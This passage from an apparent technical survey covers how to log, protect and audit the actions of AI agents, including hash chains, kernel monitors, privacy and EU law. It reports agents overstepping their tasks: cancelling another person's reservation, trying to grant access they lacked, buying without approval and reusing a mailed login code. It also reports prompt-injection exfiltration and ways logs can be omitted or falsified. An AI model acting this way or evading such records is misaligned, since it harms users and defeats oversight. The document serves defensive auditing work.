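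A stricter test is whether an auditor can tell from the record if a particular rule was followed. Nian and colleagues prove that compliance is undecidable when a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many events the log holds. For example, a rule might say "change an address only after confirmation from the registered one". If the log has no field for authority evidence, an auditor can't tell whether the assistant obeyed. If the field exists and software wrote "none" in it after looking for a confirmation, the auditor can establish a violation. Software should therefore write "none" rather than omit the field.

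Nian and colleagues' proof covers only rules that a program can check. They have not yet measured their whole framework on a single deployed system, and they do not say how high ACR or RF should be.

### Full content, summaries and hashes

The fullest record would keep every prompt, argument and result word for word. That takes storage and gathers private information in one place, so designers look for a smaller record.

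Part of the storage problem comes from repetition. Some agent frameworks save a checkpoint at every step so that a run can resume after a crash, and each checkpoint contains the whole history so far. In a run of twenty steps, the text of the opening request is stored twenty times. The Agent Execution Record stores each step once, and Vispute and Kadam's preliminary analysis suggests it takes up much less space. An organisation may therefore be able to keep more of the original content than the size of its checkpoints suggests.

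A summary saves more space, but its author has to guess what a later reader will need. AgentTrace stores summaries of arguments and results. "Shared one file with one recipient" is a fair summary of the call in the mailbox run, but it leaves out the recipient's name, which a reader needs to judge whether the call was appropriate.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can read the data back from it. Chen and colleagues argue that hashing arguments and outputs preserves auditability while limiting how much personal data the log holds. This is true for some checks. If software hashes the address a requester supplied and the address on file, a program can detect that they differ without either address appearing in the log. The software has to standardise capital letters first, or the same address capitalised differently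 will produce different hashes. It should also mix in a secret key, because otherwise anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

A hash doesn't preserve meaning, so an auditor can't compare a file share with the request "Summarise my unread mail" if the log contains only a hash of that request. The hash can confirm that a copy kept elsewhere is unaltered, but only while the copy exists. Chen and colleagues' own example reflects this difficulty, with the file path in plain text beside the hash of the arguments. Nian and colleagues list hashed summaries and selective recording among the ways to reduce overhead, but concede that they haven't established which privacy measures leave enough information for an audit.

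How each field is recorded should depend on how a reviewer will use it. The request, the evidence that the agent was authorized, and the arguments of any call that changes something need to stay readable, with restricted access where they are sensitive. For bulky results, such as a long document that the agent only read, a reference and a hash may be enough. However, an outsider could plant an instruction in a document and later edit or delete it, so text from outsiders is worth copying in full.

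### Reasons in free text or fixed fields

Agents usually explain themselves in prose, which Vispute and Kadam argue is a poor basis for comparing runs. In their example, two runs check the same database component with identical calls, one because the agent is working through the infrastructure layer by layer and the other because the agent has recognised a code in an error message. Either agent may fail to mention its reason, and if both mention one, they will word it differently. Vispute and Kadam compare this to keeping customers' addresses in free-text notes instead of separate columns for street and city.

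With fixed fields, an analyst can count how often an agent abandons its plan after one step, or find which kinds of evidence tend to come before a wrong diagnosis. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, similarly favours recording whole runs as typed events, such as a user request, a tool call or a write to memory, rather than only as a free-form transcript. Software can then link the events into a graph that shows which evidence supports or contradicts a claim.

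Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that a model may fill required fields with plausible but empty entries, and that asking for structured reasons may produce more words without more insight. Fixed fields also don't standardize the wording of entries. "Check the listener" and "verify database connectivity" may describe the same intent, but a program that counts exact matches will treat them as different.

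Wang and colleagues make the related point that records with the same structure can mean different things. One team's "intent" field might hold the user's request while another's holds the agent's explanation, and a detector trained on both would mix two kinds of evidence. Giving the request and the explanation separate field names would prevent this.

Free text can also capture information that no field was designed for. If an agent writes "the message from Northfield tells me to share the price list", that is the reviewer's best clue in the run. A form with a single intent field might reduce it to "share file with partner".

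It makes sense to keep both structured fields and the agent's original words. Software can fill the fixed fields with facts it already has, such as the requester, the target and the policy version. The record can hold the agent's reason both as a category from a short list, so that reasons can be counted, and in the agent's own words. Wang and colleagues describe a similar system for events in general. It uses a language model to convert events into a standard format during the run and keeps the raw versions. In tests of the prototype, the conversion succeeded less often as the events became more varied, which is a good reason to keep the originals.

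## Capturing the record and protecting it

Software has to fill in the fields while the agent runs, either from inside the agent or at a boundary the agent must cross before it affects anything, such as a gateway in front of its tools or the operating system underneath. Code inside the agent has access to the request and the model's reasoning, so it can record reasons, but only where a developer has installed it. Software at the boundary can detect effects but must then match them to the tasks they belong to.

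### Recording from inside the agent

Programmers call recording code inside a program instrumentation. AgentTrace, from AlSayyad and colleagues, does this with the wrappers introduced in the opening section. Suppose the office agent has a method named `share_file`. AgentTrace puts a wrapper with the same name and parameters in its place, and each call then goes through four steps:

1. The wrapper creates a trace identifier and a span identifier. If the call belongs to a run that already has a trace identifier, it reuses that one.
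2. It logs the "start" event, with the method's name and a summary of the arguments, and runs the original method.
3. It logs any marked-off reasoning separately and removes it from the result.
4. It logs the "complete" event and returns the result to the agent. If the method failed, it logs the error and passes it on, so the agent reacts as it would have without the wrapper.

Because the logger writes the "start" event before the call, an investigator can see that a call was attempted even if it never finished. If the machine crashes halfway through a file share, the log contains a start event but no record of the call ending. A logger that wrote only after a success would have no record of the call at all.

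The wrapper covers only the methods that a developer selected. If the agent runs a shell command that launches another program, AgentTrace can log the command but not what that program does. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed the system so that a logging failure never blocks the agent. This keeps the service running, but the agent can then act without leaving a record.

A company that buys an agent usually can't rewrite its code, but some coding agents offer hooks, fixed points where the agent runs an outside program. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search and security company used hooks to record what Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, does on its staff's computers. A script of about 280 lines writes one log entry per event. In the two months after a rollout in May, it logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. The company was surprised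 to find that its agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and that they connected to more than 300 different tool servers. Its earlier list had included only the servers people remembered to mention.

Before some actions, Cursor waits for the hook script to return "allow", "deny" or "ask", so a hook can block actions as well as record them. Elastic's script approves everything, and it sends the approval before writing to the log, so a bug loses a log entry but never delays an engineer. Cursor also proceeds by default if the script crashes before responding. Letting actions proceed is sensible for a first look at what coding agents do. For an agent that can hand over someone's account, the opposite setting, where an action waits if the log can't record it, is easier to defend.

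Such a system can also fail without anyone noticing, as Elastic found. Cursor silently ignored the script when the path to it contained a space. It also read the hook settings only at start-up, so the deployment tools reported success on machines that sent nothing until someone restarted Cursor. An employee with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and personal Cursor accounts bypass the version that Elastic distributes through its company account. Elastic therefore keeps a separate inventory of machines with the agent installed and looks for any that are active but send no events.

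Logging from inside the agent doesn't necessarily capture its reasons either. Elastic's log contains commands, file paths and tool names, but not the prompt or the model's reasoning. Elastic concedes that the log therefore doesn't show intent, and that a hijacked agent could be detected only through its actions.

### Recording at a boundary

A tool gateway is a server that relays the agent's tool calls to other services. It can log the arguments and result of each call whatever the agent's own code does. In the mailbox run, it would record that office-agent had shared supplier-prices with Dana Reyes even if the agent's log were empty. But its log wouldn't show that the manager had asked only for a summary, unless other software passed her request to the gateway. It also misses any call that bypasses it, which an agent with a shell and an open network connection may be able to make.

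The operating system sits below the gateway and is harder to bypass. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The monitor uses two sets of probes. One attaches to the functions that encryption libraries use to send and receive data, where it can read the agent's prompts and the model's replies in plain text. The other records what the agent's processes do, such as starting programs, opening files and connecting to other computers. A filter in the kernel discards events from unrelated programs.

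The monitor then has to link each action to the reply that caused it, and it uses three clues:

- **Process lineage.** It follows which process started which, so it can trace the work of a launched program back to the agent.
- **Timing.** It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply.
- **Matching arguments.** It checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply appears again in the action.

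Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an attack they designed. They asked a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which a second language model flagged as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. An ordinary application log might have contained only a successful "execute script" call.

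Zheng and colleagues go too far in writing that the clues together "definitively establish" cause and effect. A file name that turns up half a second after a reply is good circumstantial evidence. But if the agent schedules a job with the operating system for midnight, the job will fall outside the time window and quite possibly outside the agent's family of processes. Probes on the agent's machine also capture little of the work done elsewhere. For the office agent, they would show the request to the file service but not what the service did with it.

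The measured slowdowns are small. Zheng and colleagues ran each of three coding tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without. Writing code took 23.64 seconds instead of 22.54, or 4.9% longer. Analysing a code repository took 3.4% longer and compiling one took 0.4% longer. The paper's claim of less than 3% is based on the mean, 2.9%. Part of a one-second difference could be noise, because there were so few runs and a language model's response time varies. The paper doesn't report the overhead of the second model that reads the trace, which could well exceed that of the probes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for a kernel-level tool that tracks which processes accessed which files. The test workloads took 0.2% to 3.5% longer and used 0.6% to 3.7% more system processor time.

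### Joining the two records

A shared trace identifier removes most of the guesswork. The agent's software attaches it to every outgoing call, and the gateway copies it into its own log. The mailbox run might then look like this:

```
agent log    trace=7f3a span=01            request="Summarise my unread mail"
agent log    trace=7f3a span=04 parent=01  read_message sender=outside
agent log    trace=7f3a span=05 parent=01  share_file reason="Dana needs the

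current prices for her review"
gateway log  trace=7f3a span=06 parent=05  share_file supplier-prices

to="Dana Reyes" result=OK
```

A reviewer who begins with the gateway's entry can search for 7f3a and find that the manager never asked for a file share.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's policy allows its document agent to email an attachment to an outsider only if a person has already approved both the recipient and the file. For one email, the agent's log refers to an approval, the firm's authorisation server shows that a signed-in user gave it, and the mail gateway shows delivery four seconds later with a matching attachment. Records from three separate systems match, so the email met the policy. For another email, the agent's log has no shared identifier and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this case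 undecidable, because a missing record of approval doesn't show that nobody approved.

The identifier helps only if every piece of software passes it on. AgentTrace's wrapper starts by creating a new identifier if none arrives. If the office agent asks a second agent for help in a plain message without the identifier, the second agent's wrapper would start a new trace, and both logs would look complete with nothing to connect them. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may also have their own credentials and memories, in which case the final request comes from a different caller too. Even a single agent can break the link if it saves an instruction from a message to memory on Monday and acts on it in a new run on Tuesday.

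An operator could require every handoff between agents to carry the trace identifier and the span that led to it, and set the gateway to refuse calls without them. A lost link would then cause a visible failure instead of a gap that someone discovers during an investigation.

Even an unbroken trace shows only that a call took place within a run. The hijacked file share has the same valid identifier as the mail summary, so a reviewer still has to compare the call with the request. An agent that can choose its own identifier can also attach an action to somebody else's task, which is a reason to let the gateway or the platform issue identifiers.

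Few published systems combine events captured at a boundary with records from inside the agent. Wang and colleagues name four logging approaches that capture boundary events, and only two of them also use the agent's internal records.

### Storage the agent cannot reach

AgentTrace's files are append-only in that its own code only adds lines. Any other program that can write to the same folder can change them, and an agent with shell access may be able to run such a program. Elastic's log has the same weakness on macOS, where the user can edit the local file before its entries reach the central store.

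Log entries are safer if they are sent off the machine at once, using a credential that can add entries but not alter or delete them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends storage with an object lock, which refuses changes until a set date. In an experiment with coding agents, Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) kept a log outside the agent's software, gave the programs that wrote it separate database accounts, and confined each run to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy. No outside connection got past the proxy in any of 84 runs.

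These measures keep the agent away from the log, but the company that operates both still controls the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that one still has to trust the operator when an append-only log sits in the operator's own domain. This may not matter for a team looking for faults in its own agent, but a regulator looking into an incident like the Instagram takeovers would be relying on a record held by the company under investigation.

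### A hash chain on three records

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple prototype. Each record's hash covers the record's own content and the hash of the record before it. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the content of record *i* and ‖ means "joined to", then

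$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(r_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = \mathrm{GENESIS}$$

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager asks for a summary of unread mail | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent reads a message from an outside sender | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | The agent shares supplier-prices with Dana Reyes | b904 | 2fd8 |

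Suppose an employee tries to hide the planted instruction by changing "an outside sender" in record 2 to "the manager". A checking program starts from GENESIS and recomputes each hash. Record 1 still gives 7c1e, but record 2 now gives e35a instead of the logged b904, so the program reports a break there.

The employee could replace the stored hash of record 2 with e35a. Record 2 would then pass, but record 3 would fail because it still lists b904 as the previous hash. If the employee also corrected that value and recomputed record 3's hash, which would now be 91cc, the whole log would pass.

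At that point, only a copy of the old final hash, 2fd8, stored where the employee can't reach it, would reveal the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' calls from a separate machine, lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it outside the system for this purpose. The copy would also reveal if the employee had simply deleted record 3, because records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, but it would end in b904 instead of 2fd8. Entries added after the last copy aren't protected, so an operator who stores a hash once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting.

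Another defence is to mix a secret key into each hash, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, such as altering an entry, swapping two entries and deleting one from the middle. Each test used a log of ten entries, and the check detected the tampering in all 500 trials. This is close to what the mathematics guarantees against an attacker who lacks the key. The trials didn't test deletion of the final entry or an attacker who had the key. The key therefore has to be stored where the agent can't read it, and aiAuthZ's design keeps all keys off the agent's machine.

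Linking hashes is an established technique that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Certificate Transparency now applies related methods to website certificates across the internet. Later designs arrange the hashes in a tree, so an auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about twenty hashes.

### What an intact chain leaves open

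An intact hash chain whose last hash is stored elsewhere shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but the software may still have written something false or left something out.

The program that runs an agent's loop, which Dai and colleagues call the harness, carries out the model's tool calls and usually writes the log as well. In a test, they added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding tool, and made aider's harness write false records. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it detected none of the false records.

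Logs can have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, it left replies out of the log on 19 of 28 runs, for this reason or one other. A reader of those logs would see no sign that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

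Zhao proves that no analysis of the log alone can solve this. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. It may have sent nothing else, or it may also have sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, even though every email had approval only in the first. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the missing email never had an entry to sign. The proof assumes that the agent's side can omit entries, which the SWE-agent runs show is realistic. Some designers openly accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a hash-chained design, lists completeness as a non-goal.

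An auditor needs a second, separately written record to find a missing entry. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and passes verification, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the records shows that the log doesn't account for every email, but not which of these explanations is correct.

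The same reasoning applies to approvals. For one of Zhao's emails, the agent's own chat window recorded that the user had confirmed the message, but the authorisation server had no record of an approval. Zhao counts the email as a violation of the firm's policy, provided the server's log is complete. A draft on agent identity from an IETF working group likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An intent-level trace should therefore take its evidence of authority from a system the agent doesn't control.

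Dai and colleagues built and tested a system that keeps a second record, or ledger, of what a coding agent does. A proxy logs all traffic between the harness and the model, and other software logs which processes start and which files change. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. An item found only in the ledger points to an omission from the harness's record, and an item found only in the harness's record points to an invention or a rewrite. With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set, it had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers widened its list of exceptions, so operators should expect some tuning. The ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, and it took 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers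 used.

A harness that falsifies results can still put false entries in part of this ledger. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the proxy's log, so the proxy recorded the false result. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had kept the test program's exit code. These runs were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes. If an agent works through outside services, those services would need to supply the second record. A second writer can also confirm that the model produced the agent's stated reason, but not that the reason is true.

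### Private data in the trace

A trace detailed enough to judge an agent by also contains a lot of sensitive information. In the mailbox run, it includes the manager's correspondence, some of it from people who don't know that her company logs their messages. Tool calls can contain passwords and access keys. A monitor like AgentSight, which reads traffic in plain text, collects all of this whether or not it is relevant to the task.

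An operator can choose not to collect content. Elastic's script leaves out file contents, prompts and model replies, and the company told its engineers so before the rollout. Elastic says this made the conversation with them straightforward. But a log of this kind would show only the file share in the mailbox run, not the manager's request or the planted sentence.

Redaction is less drastic. AWS advises operators to remove personal data before an entry is stored, because afterwards every reader and every copy becomes a data protection concern. But redaction at that point is permanent and can remove what an investigator needs. If Meta's log had replaced every email address with "EMAIL", the address that received the reset link would have looked the same as the address on file, and the log would not have shown the Instagram takeovers. Replacing each address with a keyed hash, as described earlier,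 would have kept the difference visible.

Operators can also keep the content and limit who can read it. Elastic hides the agent fields from its general security staff and shows them only to the small team that runs the system. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every event and lets the operator disclose one event at a time, so an outside auditor can examine a disputed call without reading the rest of the mailbox. This works well when investigators already know which events they need. It is awkward for routine detection because an auditor model that reads whole trajectories needs access to everything in them. The operator then has to protect the auditor as carefully as the log.

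A person may ask a company to erase their data, but removing an entry breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* addresses this by having the chain cover a fingerprint of each entry's content instead of the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision was made and what the outcome was. The reason for the decision may be lost with the content, so this works best for entries that nobody is likely to dispute.

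How long to keep the content depends partly on how long problems take to discover. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. If Meta had kept its support traces for only 30 days, it would have deleted the traces of the earliest Instagram takeovers before it discovered the breach on day 44.

### What the law requires

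The European Union's AI Act sets the most specific legal duties on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change both periods.

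These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they begin on 2 August 2028. These delays are 16 and 12 months respectively, according to the reference site *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Some systems already on the market will have longer, under a grace period that the Omnibus clarified.

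Whether an agent falls under these rules depends on its use. An agent that screens job applications probably does, while the office agent and Meta's support assistant don't obviously belong to any of the listed fields. A covered operator must keep logs for at least six months, so AWS's 30 to 90 days for operational logs would be too short. Both articles also limit the duty to logs under the company's own control, so a provider and a deployer may each hold part of a trace with no duty to combine them.

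Article 12 doesn't require a record of an action's purpose or the authority behind it. Zhao notes that it also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email", or who should write them. More detail may come from technical standards. An international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval. Unlike the Act, the IETF draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields leave out arguments such as an email's recipient.

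In the United States, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems in general includes protecting audit records from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. NIST's newer draft on AI documentation, from July 2026, covers only models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao observes that the draft therefore defines no field for an agent's approval step or for the rules that determine whether an action goes ahead.

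In its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority calls on organisations to extend identity management to agents, so that they can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. If each agent had its own identity, a reviewer could tell which one shared the price file, but not whether the manager had asked it to.

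## Anomalous patterns and the fields that reveal them

Most of the patterns in the table below are mismatches between two fields of one entry or between an entry and an earlier one, so a reviewer who checks each field separately will miss them, even with a complete trace. None of the patterns proves harm, and each resembles something that honest users and well-behaved agents do.

| Pattern | Fields to compare | Harmless look-alike |
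|---|---|---|
| Account change without proof of ownership | Requester, resource owner, authority evidence | An owner who has lost an old mailbox |
| One contact address on many accounts | New address, across many runs | An agency that manages its clients' accounts |
| Action beyond the task | Task, permitted action, operation | A preparatory step that the user didn't mention |
| Use of a credential nobody granted | Credential, its source, delegation chain | A login that the user approved for this task |
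| Sensitive data read, then sent outside | Earlier results, later arguments, recipient | A contract emailed to the client who is a party to it |
| Action traceable to outside text | Source of each instruction, task | A user who asks the agent to follow a web page |
| Repeated attempts after refusal | Policy decision, later calls | A retry after a timeout |
| Loop without progress | Arguments and results of successive calls | Waiting for a long job to finish |
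| Claim that the record contradicts | Agent's messages, calls, results | A log entry that arrives late |

### Account changes without proof of ownership

In this pattern, a call changes who can access an account, but the authority field contains nothing that links the requester to the account's owner. The Instagram takeovers are an example. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) illustrates the fault with a two-line function, which is a reconstruction, not Meta's code. The function takes an account and a new email address, stores the address and sends a reset link to it. It takes no information about the requester, so it can't check whether they own the account. The repaired version also takes the principal as an input and stops with an error unless the principal owns the account.

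A monitor can apply the same test to the trace, in case the tool's own check is missing or broken. It needs a second condition as well, because a test of ownership alone would refuse people who act with the owner's permission. The full rule might read:

```
APPLIES TO  any call that would
              change an account's email address, password
              or recovery settings, or
              send a reset link or login code to an address
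              that is not on file

PASS IF     A. evidence that predates this conversation
               shows that the requester is the owner
        OR  B. the owner has recorded a permission for this
               requester, this account and this operation,
               and the permission has not expired

OTHERWISE   hold the call and flag it "ownership not shown"
```

A signed-in session on the account or a reply from its registered address satisfies condition A, because the password or mailbox was linked to the account before the conversation began. A one-time code sent to an address the requester has just supplied doesn't satisfy it. For condition B, the owner must have given the permission while signed in; otherwise a stranger could invent the permission.

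Suppose that four people ask a support assistant to replace the email address on a café's account. All four requests are invented.

| Requester | Evidence in the trace | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, verified | Signed in to the account; confirmed the change from the registered address | Yes | No | Pass |
| The owner, unverified, who has a new phone and has lost the old mailbox | Correct username; a code returned from the new address | No | No | Flag |
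| An authorised delegate, the café's marketing manager | Signed in under her own name; the owner's unexpired permission for her to change the café's contact details | No | Yes | Pass |
| A stranger, who says the owner is in hospital and the staff need the account tonight | Correct username; a code returned from the new address | No | No | Flag |

The rule treats the locked-out owner and the stranger alike because the evidence for both is identical. Their explanations differ, but the rule doesn't use them, so a stranger gains nothing from a prepared story that may well sound more convincing than an annoyed owner's. Because the same flag applies to both requests, it needs wording that is true of both, such as "ownership not shown" rather than "account takeover".

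The rule misses some abuse. A thief who controls the registered mailbox or has stolen a signed-in session satisfies condition A, and condition B lets a dishonest delegate do anything the permission covers. The rule would still flag the marketing manager if she tried to change the password, because her permission covers only contact details.

The same comparison works for any record someone else owns. Fox News describes an agent that moved its user, Bird, from fourth to third place on a waitlist by removing another person's entry. Bird had not asked it to cancel anyone's reservation, and when he told it to undo the change, it said it could not add the person back. The booking software was also at fault because it let one account cancel another's reservation. A trace with only Bird's identity and goal would look normal, but the owner field would show that the deleted entry was not his.

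### One contact address on many accounts

Someone who takes over accounts in bulk has to receive the reset links somewhere. If they use a single mailbox, the same new address appears on one account after another, but a reviewer who reads one run at a time can't see that. The reviewer has to group the changes by new address across all runs and count the accounts in each group. Here is an invented evening's work by a support assistant, with a keyed hash in place of each address:

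| Time | Account | New address | Ownership evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:02 | @harbourcafe | a41c | None |
| 20:09 | @lena | a41c | None |
| 20:15 | @northpier | 77d0 | Owner signed in |
| 20:21 | @oak | a41c | None |

Three accounts now share the hashed address a41c. The hashes are enough to reveal this if the software uses the same key for every account and keeps it for the whole period being searched. If it changed the key each night, Monday's a41c would not match Tuesday's hash of the same address. Some mail services ignore anything after a plus sign, so "lane+1" and "lane+2" can reach the same mailbox but produce different hashes, even if the software standardises capital letters before hashing.

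Many people have legitimate reasons to use one address for several accounts. A parent may manage several children's accounts, a restaurant chain may have one account per branch, and an agency may manage accounts for dozens of clients. In most of these cases the owner is signed in or has recorded a permission, so the count is more informative if it includes only changes that fail the ownership rule. This filter removes the agency from the results but keeps a41c.

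An attacker can defeat the count by opening a new mailbox for each account. A reviewer can then look for other repeated details, such as a phone number, a device or the wording of the request. Wording may repeat because people who copy a method from a chat channel may also copy its phrases.

### Actions beyond the task

An agent can go beyond its task even when nobody has attacked it and its user would welcome the result. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an enterprise assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried the permission endpoint, the part of the application's interface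 that changes people's access.

Vuppala works through a hypothetical version with an employee called Emily, who asks for permission to view a dashboard about a customer, Acme. The agent shows her what it will submit and she confirms. The workflow then records four things: the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action. While the request is pending, she writes that the owner is out and asks whether the agent can just give her access. The agent then tries the permission endpoint. Its attempt differs from the recorded authority in one respect:

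| | Recorded authority | Attempted call |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Company assistant | Company assistant |
| Account | Emily's | Emily's |
| Resource | Acme dashboard | Acme dashboard |
| Action | Submit one request for viewing access | Grant viewing access |

A detector that compared only the agent, the user and the resource would not flag this call. An auditor model that compared the call with Emily's request would not flag it either, because by then she had asked for exactly what the agent tried to do. But Emily had no right to grant herself access, and an assistant acting for her has no more right than she does. A detector therefore has to compare the call with the permitted action as well as with the request.

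The comparison also depends on the agent having its own identity. In the design Biometric Update describes, the application identifies the caller as the assistant, rejects the permission change, and records the rejected call, linked to Emily's original request, in a log the agent cannot edit. If the agent used a shared administrator account, the permission change would succeed, and the log would attribute it to a service account that makes such changes every day.

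A missing approval can reveal the same pattern in a purchase. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Annica Benning asked her personal agent to suggest alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but an email confirmed the purchase. Her explanation is that the agent asks for approval of credit card payments, but it had used store credit. If she is right, the trace would contain the task "suggest alternatives", the operation "buy" and a policy decision that checked only the payment type. The developer could tell from the policy decision which rule to repair.

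Agents take many steps that their users never mention, and most are harmless. For example, an agent that books a meeting has to read the calendar first. Emily's agent also has a legitimate reason to contact the application about permissions, because once the request is approved it should check whether her account can open the dashboard. A rule that flagged every call about permissions would flag this check along with the attempted grant, so the rule has to distinguish calls that read permissions from calls that change them.

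Legitimate security work is especially easy to mistake for an attack. Snowflake, a data platform company, tested a detector of dangerous agent activity for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack systems to find weaknesses. The detector's initial analysis found potentially risky activity by every participant. After accounting for the testing they were permitted to do, it issued no alerts. In a separate trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. Snowflake confirmed that one case involved a rogue agent. The other two people were developing software in a way that resembled network enumeration, which is listing the machines and services on a network, as intruders often do. Snowflake plans to sell the detector and gives few details of the trials. Still, the result fits the comparison for Emily, since the permitted scope distinguished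 a tester from an intruder when their actions looked alike.

Snowflake also distinguishes agent overreach, where an agent exceeds a legitimate goal, from misuse, where a user steers the agent towards a harmful one. The task field can help tell them apart, but it is less reliable when a user splits a harmful goal into several innocent-looking requests, because each call then matches the request just before it. A reviewer has to read the requests in sequence to recognize the harmful goal.

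### Credentials nobody granted

Suppose an assistant has permission to read its user's mail so that it can sort it. She asks it to download an invoice from a supplier's website. The site sends a one-time login code to her mailbox, and the assistant opens the message, copies the code and signs in. The trace might contain these entries:

```
span=03  open_page     supplier login page      result=code required
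span=04  read_message  sender=supplier          result=one-time code
span=05  enter_code    source=span 04           result=signed in
         credential=login code   granted_by=none   approval=none
```

The user had let the assistant read her mail, and the website accepted a valid code, so an application log on either side would show a success. But the site sends the code to check that a particular person is present, and she had never agreed to let the assistant use its access to her mail to pass that check and sign in for her. The same method would work on any service that sends login codes or reset links to that mailbox.

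To reveal this, the trace needs to record which credential the agent used, where it came from and who granted it. It should store a reference to the message containing the code, not the code itself. A reference is also safer than a hash, because someone could recover a six-digit code from its hash by trying all million possible values.

A login with a credential the user has granted leaves different evidence. Android Authority's *You can now let Claude handle your passwords* (2026) describes how Anthropic's assistant logs in through the password manager 1Password. When Claude reaches a login page, the user sees which credential it wants and why, and approves the request with a fingerprint or similar check. 1Password then fills in the details without showing them to the model, and the access lasts only for the current task. A trace of this login could record the credential, the approval and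 the task. The website would receive a correct login with or without that approval, so its own log may not show whether the user approved it.

According to UA.News' *1Password launches platform for AI agents to log in without password access*, which cites Axios, US banks have begun to detect agents in customers' accounts but often struggle to tell whether the customer asked for the activity. The request exists only in the agent's records, which the bank doesn't have.

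A user may also have given a permission without realising it. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She said she had definitely not given it access to other apps. A colleague found that, on Android phones, Muse had permission by default to read notifications. Meta's spokesman said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. To resolve this disagreement, the trace would have to record whether the user or the software set the permission and what the user saw at the time, in addition to "notifications: allowed".

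### Sensitive data that leaves

Agents routinely read private files and send messages, so neither action is unusual by itself. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes single-event rules, which examine one pending action, from sequence rules, which also examine earlier entries in the same trace. In one of the paper's example sequences, sensitive data enters the agent's context and an external transfer follows.

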